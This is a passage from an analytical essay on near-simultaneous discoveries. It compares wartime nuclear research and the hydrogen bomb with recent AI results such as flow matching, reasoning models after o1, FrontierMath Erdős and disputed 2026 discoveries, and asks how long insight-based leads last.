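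These confirmations were not independent discoveries. *Bringing the News of Fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) describes how American physicists went to their laboratories to check the news. Their speed shows only how quickly a well-equipped group could use the insight after hearing about it. Nobody knows how long Hahn and Strassmann could have kept fission to themselves. The Paris chemists were still studying the same substances in 1938 and might have discovered fission within months, which would make it one of Merton's forestalled multiples. But several of the best laboratories in the world had already missed it for four years.

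### The chain reaction and the neutron count

The news of fission greatly raised the rediscovery rate for the idea of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, thought of it. He kept it secret by assigning his patent to the British Admiralty. Lev Landau had the same idea in the Soviet Union in 1934. Ord counts nobody else until January 1939, when Fermi, Joliot-Curie and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week of one another. Two finders in five years is about 0.4 a year, while three in a week is about 150 a year, so the combined rate rose roughly four hundredfold. With so few finders the ratio is very imprecise, but the increase was clearly enormous, and it didn't come from any change in the physicists' ability.

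Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski in Paris published evidence in mid-March 1939 that fission did release neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, so the lag was only days. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) shows that the two groups had been in touch about the question but had not shared results. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie in early February that fission might release neutrons and that Fermi was testing for them, but the letter made little impression in Paris.

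The French overestimated the number of their rivals, as did the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey. They believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, which required a strong radioactive source, ingenuity and an interest in chain reactions. Even so, one rival was enough to make the lag very short.

The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction barely possible, while the French estimated between three and four. The true value is about 2.5. Either estimate was enough to justify further work.

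Szilard tried to keep the numbers secret. Under his plan, physicists would send their papers to journals to establish priority, but the editors would hold them back. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused in early April, partly because a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published his group's first result. The French estimate appeared on 22 April, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments to the possibilities of uranium.

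### Insights reached in secret

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. American physicists began to censor themselves systematically in June 1940. Rivals had to reach later insights on their own or get them from allies or spies.

One of these was an estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. Physicists had thought it would take tons of ordinary uranium, which would have made a bomb impractical. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who were by then refugees in Birmingham, calculated that kilograms of the rare form uranium-235 would be enough. They reported this to the British government in a secret memorandum.

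The table shows when each country reached this and three other insights. A moderator is a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium nuclei. The dates come from Weart, Ord and the historian David Holloway, who describes the Soviet work in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

| Insight | First known | Rivals who found it themselves | Other rivals |
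|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor could work with a suitable moderator | From June 1939 | Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union, all by February 1940 | |
| A more efficient layout for a reactor | United States, July 1939 | Germany, February 1945 | Soviet Union, 1943, after reports from spies |
| A bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235 | Britain, spring 1940 | Soviet Union, 1941 | United States, 1941, from Britain; Germany apparently never |
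| Reactors could produce another bomb material, plutonium | United States, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940; Britain, early 1941 | Soviet Union, 1943, from spies |

The same few countries therefore matched one another within months on some insights but took more than five years to do so on another. Publication may partly explain some of the short lags. The German inference about plutonium came only weeks after two physicists in Berkeley published the first step towards it, although Ord doubts that rivals noticed their paper at the time.

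The Soviet estimate of 1941 built on the same published work as the British memorandum. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton did not know about the memorandum, but they had read an earlier paper by Peierls, published in an ordinary journal, on the theory of such calculations. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it. He and Frisch used the same theory in their memorandum, so the paper helped both countries reach a secret result about a year apart.

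Historians still argue about why Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German programme and Peierls's former teacher and employer, did not reach the estimate. In August 1945 British intelligence secretly recorded the captured German physicists as they heard about Hiroshima, and Heisenberg was very unclear about how much material a bomb required. The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg had known the amount all along and hid it to keep the bomb from Hitler. Others think he got the physics wrong. Holloway also describes an intermediate view, that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and so never made the effort to work it out. If so, nobody was seriously looking for the insight, and the German failure is weak evidence of how hard it was to find.

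Governments that received the insight did not always act on it at once. A British committee confirmed Frisch and Peierls's argument in July 1941 and sent its report to the United States, where the head of the uranium committee filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly there to explain the results. A Soviet spy got the report to Moscow that October. The Soviet leadership did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

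### The dispute about graphite

A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator that absorbs very few neutrons. The main candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and carbon in the form of graphite. In the spring of 1940, Herbert Anderson and Fermi measured neutron absorption in carbon and got an encouragingly low figure. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed secret.

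In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart argues that publishing the American figure could have led the Germans to use graphite, which might conceivably have changed the course of the war. On this account, the United States kept a decisive insight to itself because the Germans made an experimental error.

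Historians disagree about the error. After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe, saying that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the measurement. Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, also calls the result mistaken but considers the experiment well conceived and executed. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Bothe's measurement was correct for the graphite he had.

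Park and colleagues recalculated Bothe's result with modern data and found that air gaps had made no noticeable difference. His graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any of the American samples. His corrected absorption figure is about 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites. Bothe wrongly attributed most of the absorption to the carbon itself. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron a few months later, but his finding did not change the decision. A German army review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. This contradicts Ord, who writes that the Germans never discovered the problem.

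The Americans were also lucky. Their 1940 figure was 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value for pure carbon, but Park and colleagues think experimental errors had made it too low for the graphite the Americans used. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. The project succeeded with graphite after its physicists found a Pennsylvania manufacturer that used an unusually pure raw material, and after the government gave them the highest industrial priority. Germany lacked both the material and the spare industrial capacity.

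The two programmes also encountered the same puzzle and made the same error. In January 1941 Fermi and Bothe each burned some graphite and tested the ash, within two weeks of each other, and neither could account for more than half of the absorption he expected from the impurities. Szilard and Hanle each suggested that boron had escaped during the burning. Bothe thought this unlikely, and so did the physicist at the American company that supplied some of the graphite. Both programmes also relied on the same inaccurate measurement of how carbon scatters neutrons, which Columbia had published in 1935. The error made their absorption figures about a fifth too high.

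If Park and colleagues are right, the American secret mattered less than Weart supposed. The figure could have encouraged the Germans to look for better graphite, but they would still have had to make it. Ord adds that Soviet physicists had correctly measured how well graphite worked as a moderator and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without any rival noticing. The Soviet physicists did not pursue graphite because they had considered only an inefficient reactor layout. The graphite case is therefore weak evidence that an insight alone can sustain a long lead.

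### What Flerov inferred from the journals

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, Flerov looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* gives this account, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's timeline of his life also dates the letter to 1942. Ord places the Soviet inference in 1940, which seems early because American censorship began only in the middle of that year.

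Flerov was unusually well placed to notice the gap in publications because he knew who should have been publishing. His own discovery had also drawn no response. A blog post by the bookseller Ptak quotes the American physicist Herbert York as saying that a Soviet colleague thought the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. This account is third-hand, but it fits Flerov's reasoning.

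His letter was probably only one of several causes of the Soviet programme. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, credits intelligence reports with changing the Kremlin's mind about whether a bomb was feasible. Stalin's government put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of the programme. An archive's summary of Kurchatov's 1944 letter to Beria mentions both the intelligence reports and pressure from Soviet scientists.

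In August 1945 the United States published an official account of its atomic bomb project. The censors had meant to leave out a sentence about a technical problem with reactors, but it appeared in the first version and they removed it from the second. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

### The Soviet bomb and the four-year lag

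The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This four-year lag is a poor measure of how long it took to rediscover the ideas behind the bomb. Zeldovich and Khariton had estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need by 1941, eight years before the Soviet test. The American project employed some 125,000 people at its peak, and by Ord's figures, all the scientific work came to only about 8% of its cost.

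The Soviet project had perhaps a thousand people in early 1945 and more than 600,000 by 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. When Stalin made the bomb his highest priority in August 1945, his government did not know where it would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov estimated saved about a year on the first reactor. Finding uranium and building the factories made the lag longer than the physics alone required.

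Spying helped the Soviets test a bomb only four years after the Americans did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the design. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had decided to copy it because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have succeeded without the intelligence, though more slowly. Nobody knows how much more slowly, so the four-year gap sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how long independent rediscovery would have taken.

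The Soviet case can count as independent for some ideas but not others. Landau's chain reaction, Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery and the 1941 estimate were Soviet work. Soviet physicists learned of plutonium's importance and the design of the first bomb from spies. The reactor layout falls in between. They had believed that a reactor could not run on ordinary uranium until spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were building such reactors. They then reconsidered the problem and found the efficient layout almost immediately, apparently needing only to know that a solution existed.

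Many Soviet scientists did not know which of their ideas had come from spies. Kurchatov passed on some of the intelligence without revealing its source, and his colleagues assumed that another Soviet group had done the work or credited his intuition. Some learned only after the archives opened that results they had thought were Soviet had come from abroad. A scientist's sincere belief that his country made a discovery independently is therefore weak evidence that it did.

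### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is much more powerful than the fission bomb and also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Five countries had tested one by the end of 1968, and all five relied on a central idea that American physicists reached in 1951. The dates when the other four countries reached it depend heavily on participants' recollections, because their governments have kept many of the records secret.

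| Country | Who reached the central idea, and when | First full test | Evidence for independence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller, early 1951 | November 1952 | First to find it | |
| Soviet Union | Andrei Sakharov, Zeldovich and colleagues, spring 1954 | November 1955 | Britain had arrested Fuchs in February 1950, before the American idea existed | Fuchs had passed on earlier American work; the Soviets knew of the American tests |
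| Britain | William Penney's team, about 1955 | November 1957 | American law kept weapon designs from Britain until 1958 | British scientists had worked at Los Alamos; Britain studied debris from other countries' tests |
| China | Yu Min and colleagues, late 1965 | June 1967 | Soviet advisers had left in 1960, and no public evidence shows that anyone passed on the idea | Soviet experts had helped the earlier nuclear programme; three countries had already succeeded |
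| France | Michel Carayol, early 1967 | August 1968 | Carayol made his proposal before any known foreign help | His colleagues reportedly took it up only after a British official hinted that it was right |

All four later countries got the idea, and there is at least some evidence that each found it independently. If they did, the rate of duplication was 100%, yet the lags ranged from about three to sixteen years. This is strong evidence against the third premise, that frequent duplication means rivals will soon catch up. The lags would probably have been longer if the later countries had not known that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

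Part of the lag is time before a country started looking. American physicists began thinking about a hydrogen bomb in 1942 and took about nine years to find the central idea. Sakharov joined a Soviet group working on the problem in 1948, six years before it succeeded. Chinese theorists started around the end of 1960 and took about five years. Measured from the start of its own search, China was at least as fast as the Soviet Union, although its lag behind the United States was nearly five times as long as the Soviet lag. Estimating λ from the full fifteen years would make the Chinese physicists look about three times slower than they were.

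### Which insights had short lags

The shortest lag in this history was a few days, for the neutron measurements of March 1939. The groundwork had just been published, the physicists knew exactly what they wanted to measure, and more than one group had the equipment. These conditions usually occurred together, so it is hard to say how much each shortened the lag. The evidence is strongest for published groundwork, because the news of fission made the chain reaction much easier for the same physicists to think of.

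Everyone who looked for the central idea of the hydrogen bomb after 1952 knew that such a weapon could work, but finding the idea still took years, so a known goal was not enough to make the lag short. Only a small group in each country had access to the secret research. Having many groups probably helps, but the neutron measurements show that two can be enough if both are asking the right question.

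The German reactor programme had all three advantages at the start and still took more than five years to find the layout that Szilard had found in July 1939. Its physicists mostly experimented with a less efficient layout and did not try the better one until February 1945. Ord gives a similar explanation for the wartime failure of centrifuges, a method of separating uranium-235 that American and Soviet teams both abandoned. The teams had committed too early to one basic design and tried only small changes to it. After the war, small teams in both countries made centrifuges work with engineering techniques that had already existed.

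## Near-simultaneous results in AI

According to the fourth premise, AI laboratories share foundations, as the scientists in the catalogues of multiples did. Until about 2022 they plainly did, because the leading companies published most of their methods and competitors could read a new paper the day it appeared. The largest American laboratories have since stopped explaining how they train their best models, although the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still publish a good deal. If rivals nevertheless keep reaching the same results at about the same time, without getting them from one another, that supports the premise.

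### Methods that several groups published at once

In the autumn of 2022, three groups published, within a month of each other, much the same method for training image generators. *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu and Gong, 2022) introduced rectified flow on 7 September. *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants* (Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 2022) followed on 30 September. On 6 October, *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave the method the name it is now best known by, flow matching.

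A generator of this kind starts from random noise and gradually changes it into a picture. A picture is stored as a long list of numbers, so the noise and the finished picture are two points in a space with many dimensions. The generator needs a rule that gives the velocity, meaning direction and speed, at every point and time. In the simplest version of the method, the trainer draws a straight line from a random noise point x₀ to a real picture x₁. At a random time t between 0 and 1, the point on the line is (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and its velocity is x₁ − x₀. A neural network predicts this velocity from the point and the time, and training reduces its squared error.

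Suppose each picture were a single number. On a line from 2 to 10, the point at t = 0.25 is 4 and the velocity is 8. But a line from 6 to −2 also passes through 4 then, with a velocity of −8. The point and time don't determine the line, so the network learns to predict the average velocity, which is 0 if the two lines are equally common. Lipman and colleagues proved that following these average velocities still turns the noise distribution into the right distribution of pictures.

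The groundwork for flow matching was already public. Researchers had defined generators by their velocities since 2018, but training one meant repeatedly simulating the whole path, which was very slow. Diffusion models, the standard image generators of the time, took much less compute to train but were restricted to a few kinds of path. A result from 2011 had shown how to train such a model on one example at a time and still get the right answer on average, and Lipman and colleagues credit it as their inspiration. Others had already come close to the same method. One team used straight blends of noise and data in 2021 but needed integrals that were hard to estimate. Another team, which included four of the five people who later wrote the flow matching paper, published a similar method in 2022 that gave slightly wrong gradients. Lipman and colleagues also note that their first theorem follows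 from one that Stefano Peluchetti had published in 2021.

The versions differ in scope. Liu and Gong's could move between any two collections of data, while Lipman and colleagues' also covered the curved paths of diffusion models. But the differences hardly matter to people who use the method. *FLOWR* (2025), which uses it to design drug-like molecules, credits all three papers together.

Lipman and colleagues write that the other two groups reached similar objectives concurrently, and the dates make this believable. Hardly anyone could read a paper, prove several theorems about its method and train generators on a large collection of photographs in 29 days. This is therefore a good example of an independent multiple, and the literature the three groups shared explains it well.

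In February 2025, the competing companies DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods, two days apart, for reducing the work language models do on long texts. DeepSeek's was Native Sparse Attention and Moonshot's was Mixture of Block Attention, or MoBA. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Standard attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. Both methods divide the text into blocks and compare each token only with the tokens in the blocks that look most relevant. For the last token in a text of 100,000, standard attention makes about 100,000 comparisons. If the model instead compares that token with one summary for each of 100 blocks of 1,000 tokens each, and then with every token in the best five blocks, it makes 5,100.

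*RWKV-X* (2025) describes both methods and shows how they differ. DeepSeek's also gives each token compressed summaries of the text and a window of the most recent tokens, while Moonshot's can switch between reading selected blocks and reading everything. *RWKV-X* adds a third method, SeerAttention, which also learns what to skip, and traces its selection mechanism to "mixture of experts" models, in which a small network sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. MoBA's full name, Mixture of Block Attention, suggests the same origin. Researchers had tried choosing tokens by their content years earlier, in "routing transformers". *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026) cites that work along with both 2025 methods and several later variants.

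DeepSeek and Moonshot published two days apart, which was too little time for either to have worked out its method from the other's paper. The discoveries themselves could have been much further apart. Moonshot reported that its chatbot was already using MoBA, so the company had the idea well before it published. It may even have released a finished report because DeepSeek had just published. The dates also cover only companies that wanted to publish, so they would not show whether an American laboratory had been secretly using the same idea for a year.

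### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI, which keeps its methods secret, released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and it was far better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, which had similar abilities, both appeared 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both published how they had done it. The core of the method is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on questions whose answers a computer can check:

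1. The trainers collect questions such as mathematics problems with a known result, or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
3. A program checks the final answers and gives each a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody marks the reasoning.
4. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely.
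5. The trainers repeat this with a great many questions.

DeepSeek's procedure for the fourth step subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of sixteen answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are those it gets right only some of the time. Training makes reasoning that leads to right answers more frequent, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

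DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero in this way, with no worked examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following a required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final model, DeepSeek began with several thousand examples of readable reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then had the model write many answers, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 examples that included these. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

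One explanation for the short lag is that DeepSeek and Moonshot discovered the method independently. DeepSeek had published its reward procedure in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. It released a preview of its reasoning model only ten weeks after o1, which would have been very quick for a team starting from nothing. Many researchers had expected a reasoning model to need a second model to grade every step, or a search through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek and Moonshot separately concluded that neither was necessary. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both without success, and Moonshot reported that it had done without them. The two companies appear to have made the same discovery independently of each other.

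DeepSeek and Moonshot had a hint from OpenAI. When OpenAI announced o1, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that the model's accuracy kept improving with more training and more time to think. Competitors learned from this that the approach worked and was worth a great deal of compute. They didn't learn how to set the rewards, and OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users apart from a few examples. DeepSeek and Moonshot were therefore in much the same position as the Soviet physicists who found the efficient reactor layout soon after learning that reactors could run on ordinary uranium. A hint would also explain why the two companies finished on the same day, since both heard the news on the same day.

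The 130 days are therefore weak evidence of how long the method would have stayed exclusive if OpenAI had not announced it. OpenAI had the method for longer than that. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers were excited about a project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems. It later reported that this project had become o1. If OpenAI had the central insight by November 2023, the lag was at least fourteen months, and for the last four of them rivals knew that the approach worked.

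Distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another, would be leakage. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek responded indirectly, during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add details about its training data. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from the web, which already contained text written by other companies' AI.

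The reviewers could not inspect everything DeepSeek had done, so its denial is not proof. Reviewer Lewis Tunstall said that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other groups' replications suggested the method worked well enough without copied examples. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review, so others could verify the work. R1-Zero also counts against the accusation. It had no examples to copy during reinforcement learning, so any help from OpenAI's models must have come earlier, through the text DeepSeek used to train the underlying model. That text may have made the model a better starting point, but it could hardly have contained o1's hidden reasoning.

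The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek and Moonshot already had most of the groundwork, learned from o1 where to put their effort, and relied on distillation for at most a secondary role. OpenAI has never published its own method, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies found the same insight as OpenAI or a different one that has the same effect.

### Equal scores on the same test

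That uncertainty is greater when neither side publishes. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced two days apart that their experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth.

Such a test can hide large differences. The sixth problem was much harder than the others, so a model that could barely solve the first five would get the same 35 points as one that solved them easily. Dozens of the teenage contestants also scored exactly 35, which is not evidence that they all prepared in the same way. Both companies said they had used reinforcement learning and let their models think for a long time. Google DeepMind said it had also given its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice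 on olympiad problems. Neither company released enough detail to show whether the two had any new idea in common.

A similar coincidence occurred in spring 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both completed every stage of the same test range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack. Equal ability may be all that matters to a competitor or a government, but the result can count as a multiple only if the same insight lies behind both models' success. Without a shared insight, one company might have used more compute to train a larger model, while the other gave its model more practice on hacking tasks.

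Models of similar ability may also make different discoveries at about the same time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a paper on a set of open mathematical problems, mentions two of the year's best-known AI results. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in the plane. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, in algebra, which he said he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

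### Problems that only one model solved

All these cases are known because somebody announced a success. In a 2026 lecture about AI results, the mathematician Terence Tao complained, "Successes are announced and failures are not." The same bias affects lists of simultaneous results, because when one laboratory succeeds, rivals that tried and failed seldom say so.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoided this problem by setting the list of conjectures in advance. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and difficult of those still open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean,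 a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, solved none.

Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between two solved problems and none, given the results when Epoch AI ran Astra again on many of the problems, often with larger budgets. Without those repeat runs, the difference could easily be luck, since a model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would fail all 68 about one time in eight.

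| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1 |

Astra's two successes in the main run were on problems 74 and 126, which it solved every time it tried, always for less than $300. A rival equally good at these two problems would have been very unlikely to fail both. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra's prices are about twice those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $300 limit allowed Sol roughly twice as much text. They mistakenly let Astra's attempts run past $300 because its prices were not yet public, but corrected for this by not counting a $405 solution to problem 1.

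The gap may reflect skill at writing formal proofs as well as skill at mathematics. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, because doing so sometimes requires formalizing large pieces of known mathematics first. An earlier OpenAI proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines of Lean. Some of the rivals may therefore have had the right idea for a problem but been unable to complete the formal proof.

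According to the last column of the table, which comes from what Adamczewski and Bloom call a superficial first look, copies of a single model solved problem 126 by three different arguments. If one model can reach the same result in different ways, two companies with equal scores need not have had the same ideas.

Astra led on these problems in August, but nobody can now measure how long its lead would have lasted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions are among the more than 700 proofs by an internal model, more advanced than the public ones, that OpenAI released that month in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. So the largest known batch of new solutions came from the company that was already ahead. Now that the proofs are public, a rival's next model may have had access to them. A fair comparison would need models with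 training data from before August 2026 and, as in Epoch AI's tests, no internet access.

### Announcements and rumours as hints

An announcement can help rivals even when their own models were already good enough. In early August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by Astra to ten open problems. One solution showed that non-sofic groups, algebraic structures that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain way, exist, which mathematicians had long wondered about. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a comment reporting that two older, publicly available models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, had since proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces.

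If the comment is right, OpenAI led on this result largely because it was the first to ask a model to solve the problem. Before the announcement, a user of Claude Fable had no particular reason to choose this problem over thousands of others. Afterwards, the user knew that a model could solve it and what the answer was. The later proofs are weak evidence of independent discovery, though, because the comment does not rule out that the models had access to the published solution.

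A rumour may have had a similar effect a month later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether they could break down by predicting an infinite speed at some point. The question is a Millennium Prize Problem, worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved it. The evening before, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published a statement about his research with Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. They had spent almost a year on closely related problems, with much help from AI models, and made a breakthrough on 15 August.

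*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it heard on 1 September that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. Encouraged by this and by its new model's abilities, OpenAI set AI agents to work on all the open ones. They had a solution to Navier–Stokes on 5 September, three weeks after Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough but after only about 88 hours of searching. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that some 10,000 agents took part and that OpenAI put the price of a similar effort for a customer at $15 million. About a hundred agents began with a simpler version of the equations that ignores friction within the fluid. They found a breakdown there after roughly 50 hours, which persuaded them that the full problem was within reach.

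If OpenAI's account is complete, the rumour revealed no mathematics, but it gave OpenAI a reason to spend that much on a problem people had failed to solve for generations. It is hard to say how much of the speed came from the rumour, because the model was also new. An attempt in July with an older model might have failed even with the rumour.

The two sides may also have been connected through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, into which Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts. According to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, OpenAI said it had not seen any of their work before they released it and had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Buckmaster said he did not know whether this had happened and was not accusing anyone.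 Willison reports that OpenAI did not answer when Buckmaster asked about training on the drafts.

### The disputed enzyme

Two weeks later, Anthropic faced a similar complaint. On 23 September it announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA and a repeating pattern of DNA next to the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

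Anthropic's account makes the discovery sound independent. The company asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of such enzymes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent then noticed the repeating pattern.

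Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". His group had not published its work, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a paper on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

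Anthropic denies this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. No public evidence contradicts the denial. The duplication is also easy to explain without leakage. Other scientists had already described the enzyme itself, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this. Mestre says his group analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Claude later found. And if biologists were already doing unpublished work on many of the 20 finalists, almost any choice would have overlapped with someone's research.

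If Claude did find the system independently, this is a rare case in which we can see how long the lead from an unpublished discovery lasted. Mestre says he first identified the enzymes in 2022 and that his group found the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The lead would then be about four years for the enzymes and over a year for the RNA, which Anthropic regards as its main contribution. The lead ended when a company could afford to run 950 agents on a search that would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

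If Mestre's drafts did influence Claude, the ideas leaked in a way that earlier rivals did not have to consider. Cavendish's papers stayed in his house, and GCHQ's stayed in its files. Many researchers now type their unpublished ideas into a possible competitor's product. A model trained on those ideas could produce one of them years later with no record of where it came from, much as Wallis could not say whether he had seen the page-numbering system in his own office. The company's staff might then sincerely believe that the model had made the discovery by itself. Checking would require the company's training data and the full record of what the agents did, and Anthropic has not even published the exact prompts.

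## How much of an AI lead rests on insight

According to the fifth premise, AI leads rest on ideas that rivals could find for themselves, rather than on compute, practical skill or organisation.

### How long models stay ahead

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. No later model has led for 100 days. Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led between then and June 2026 held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

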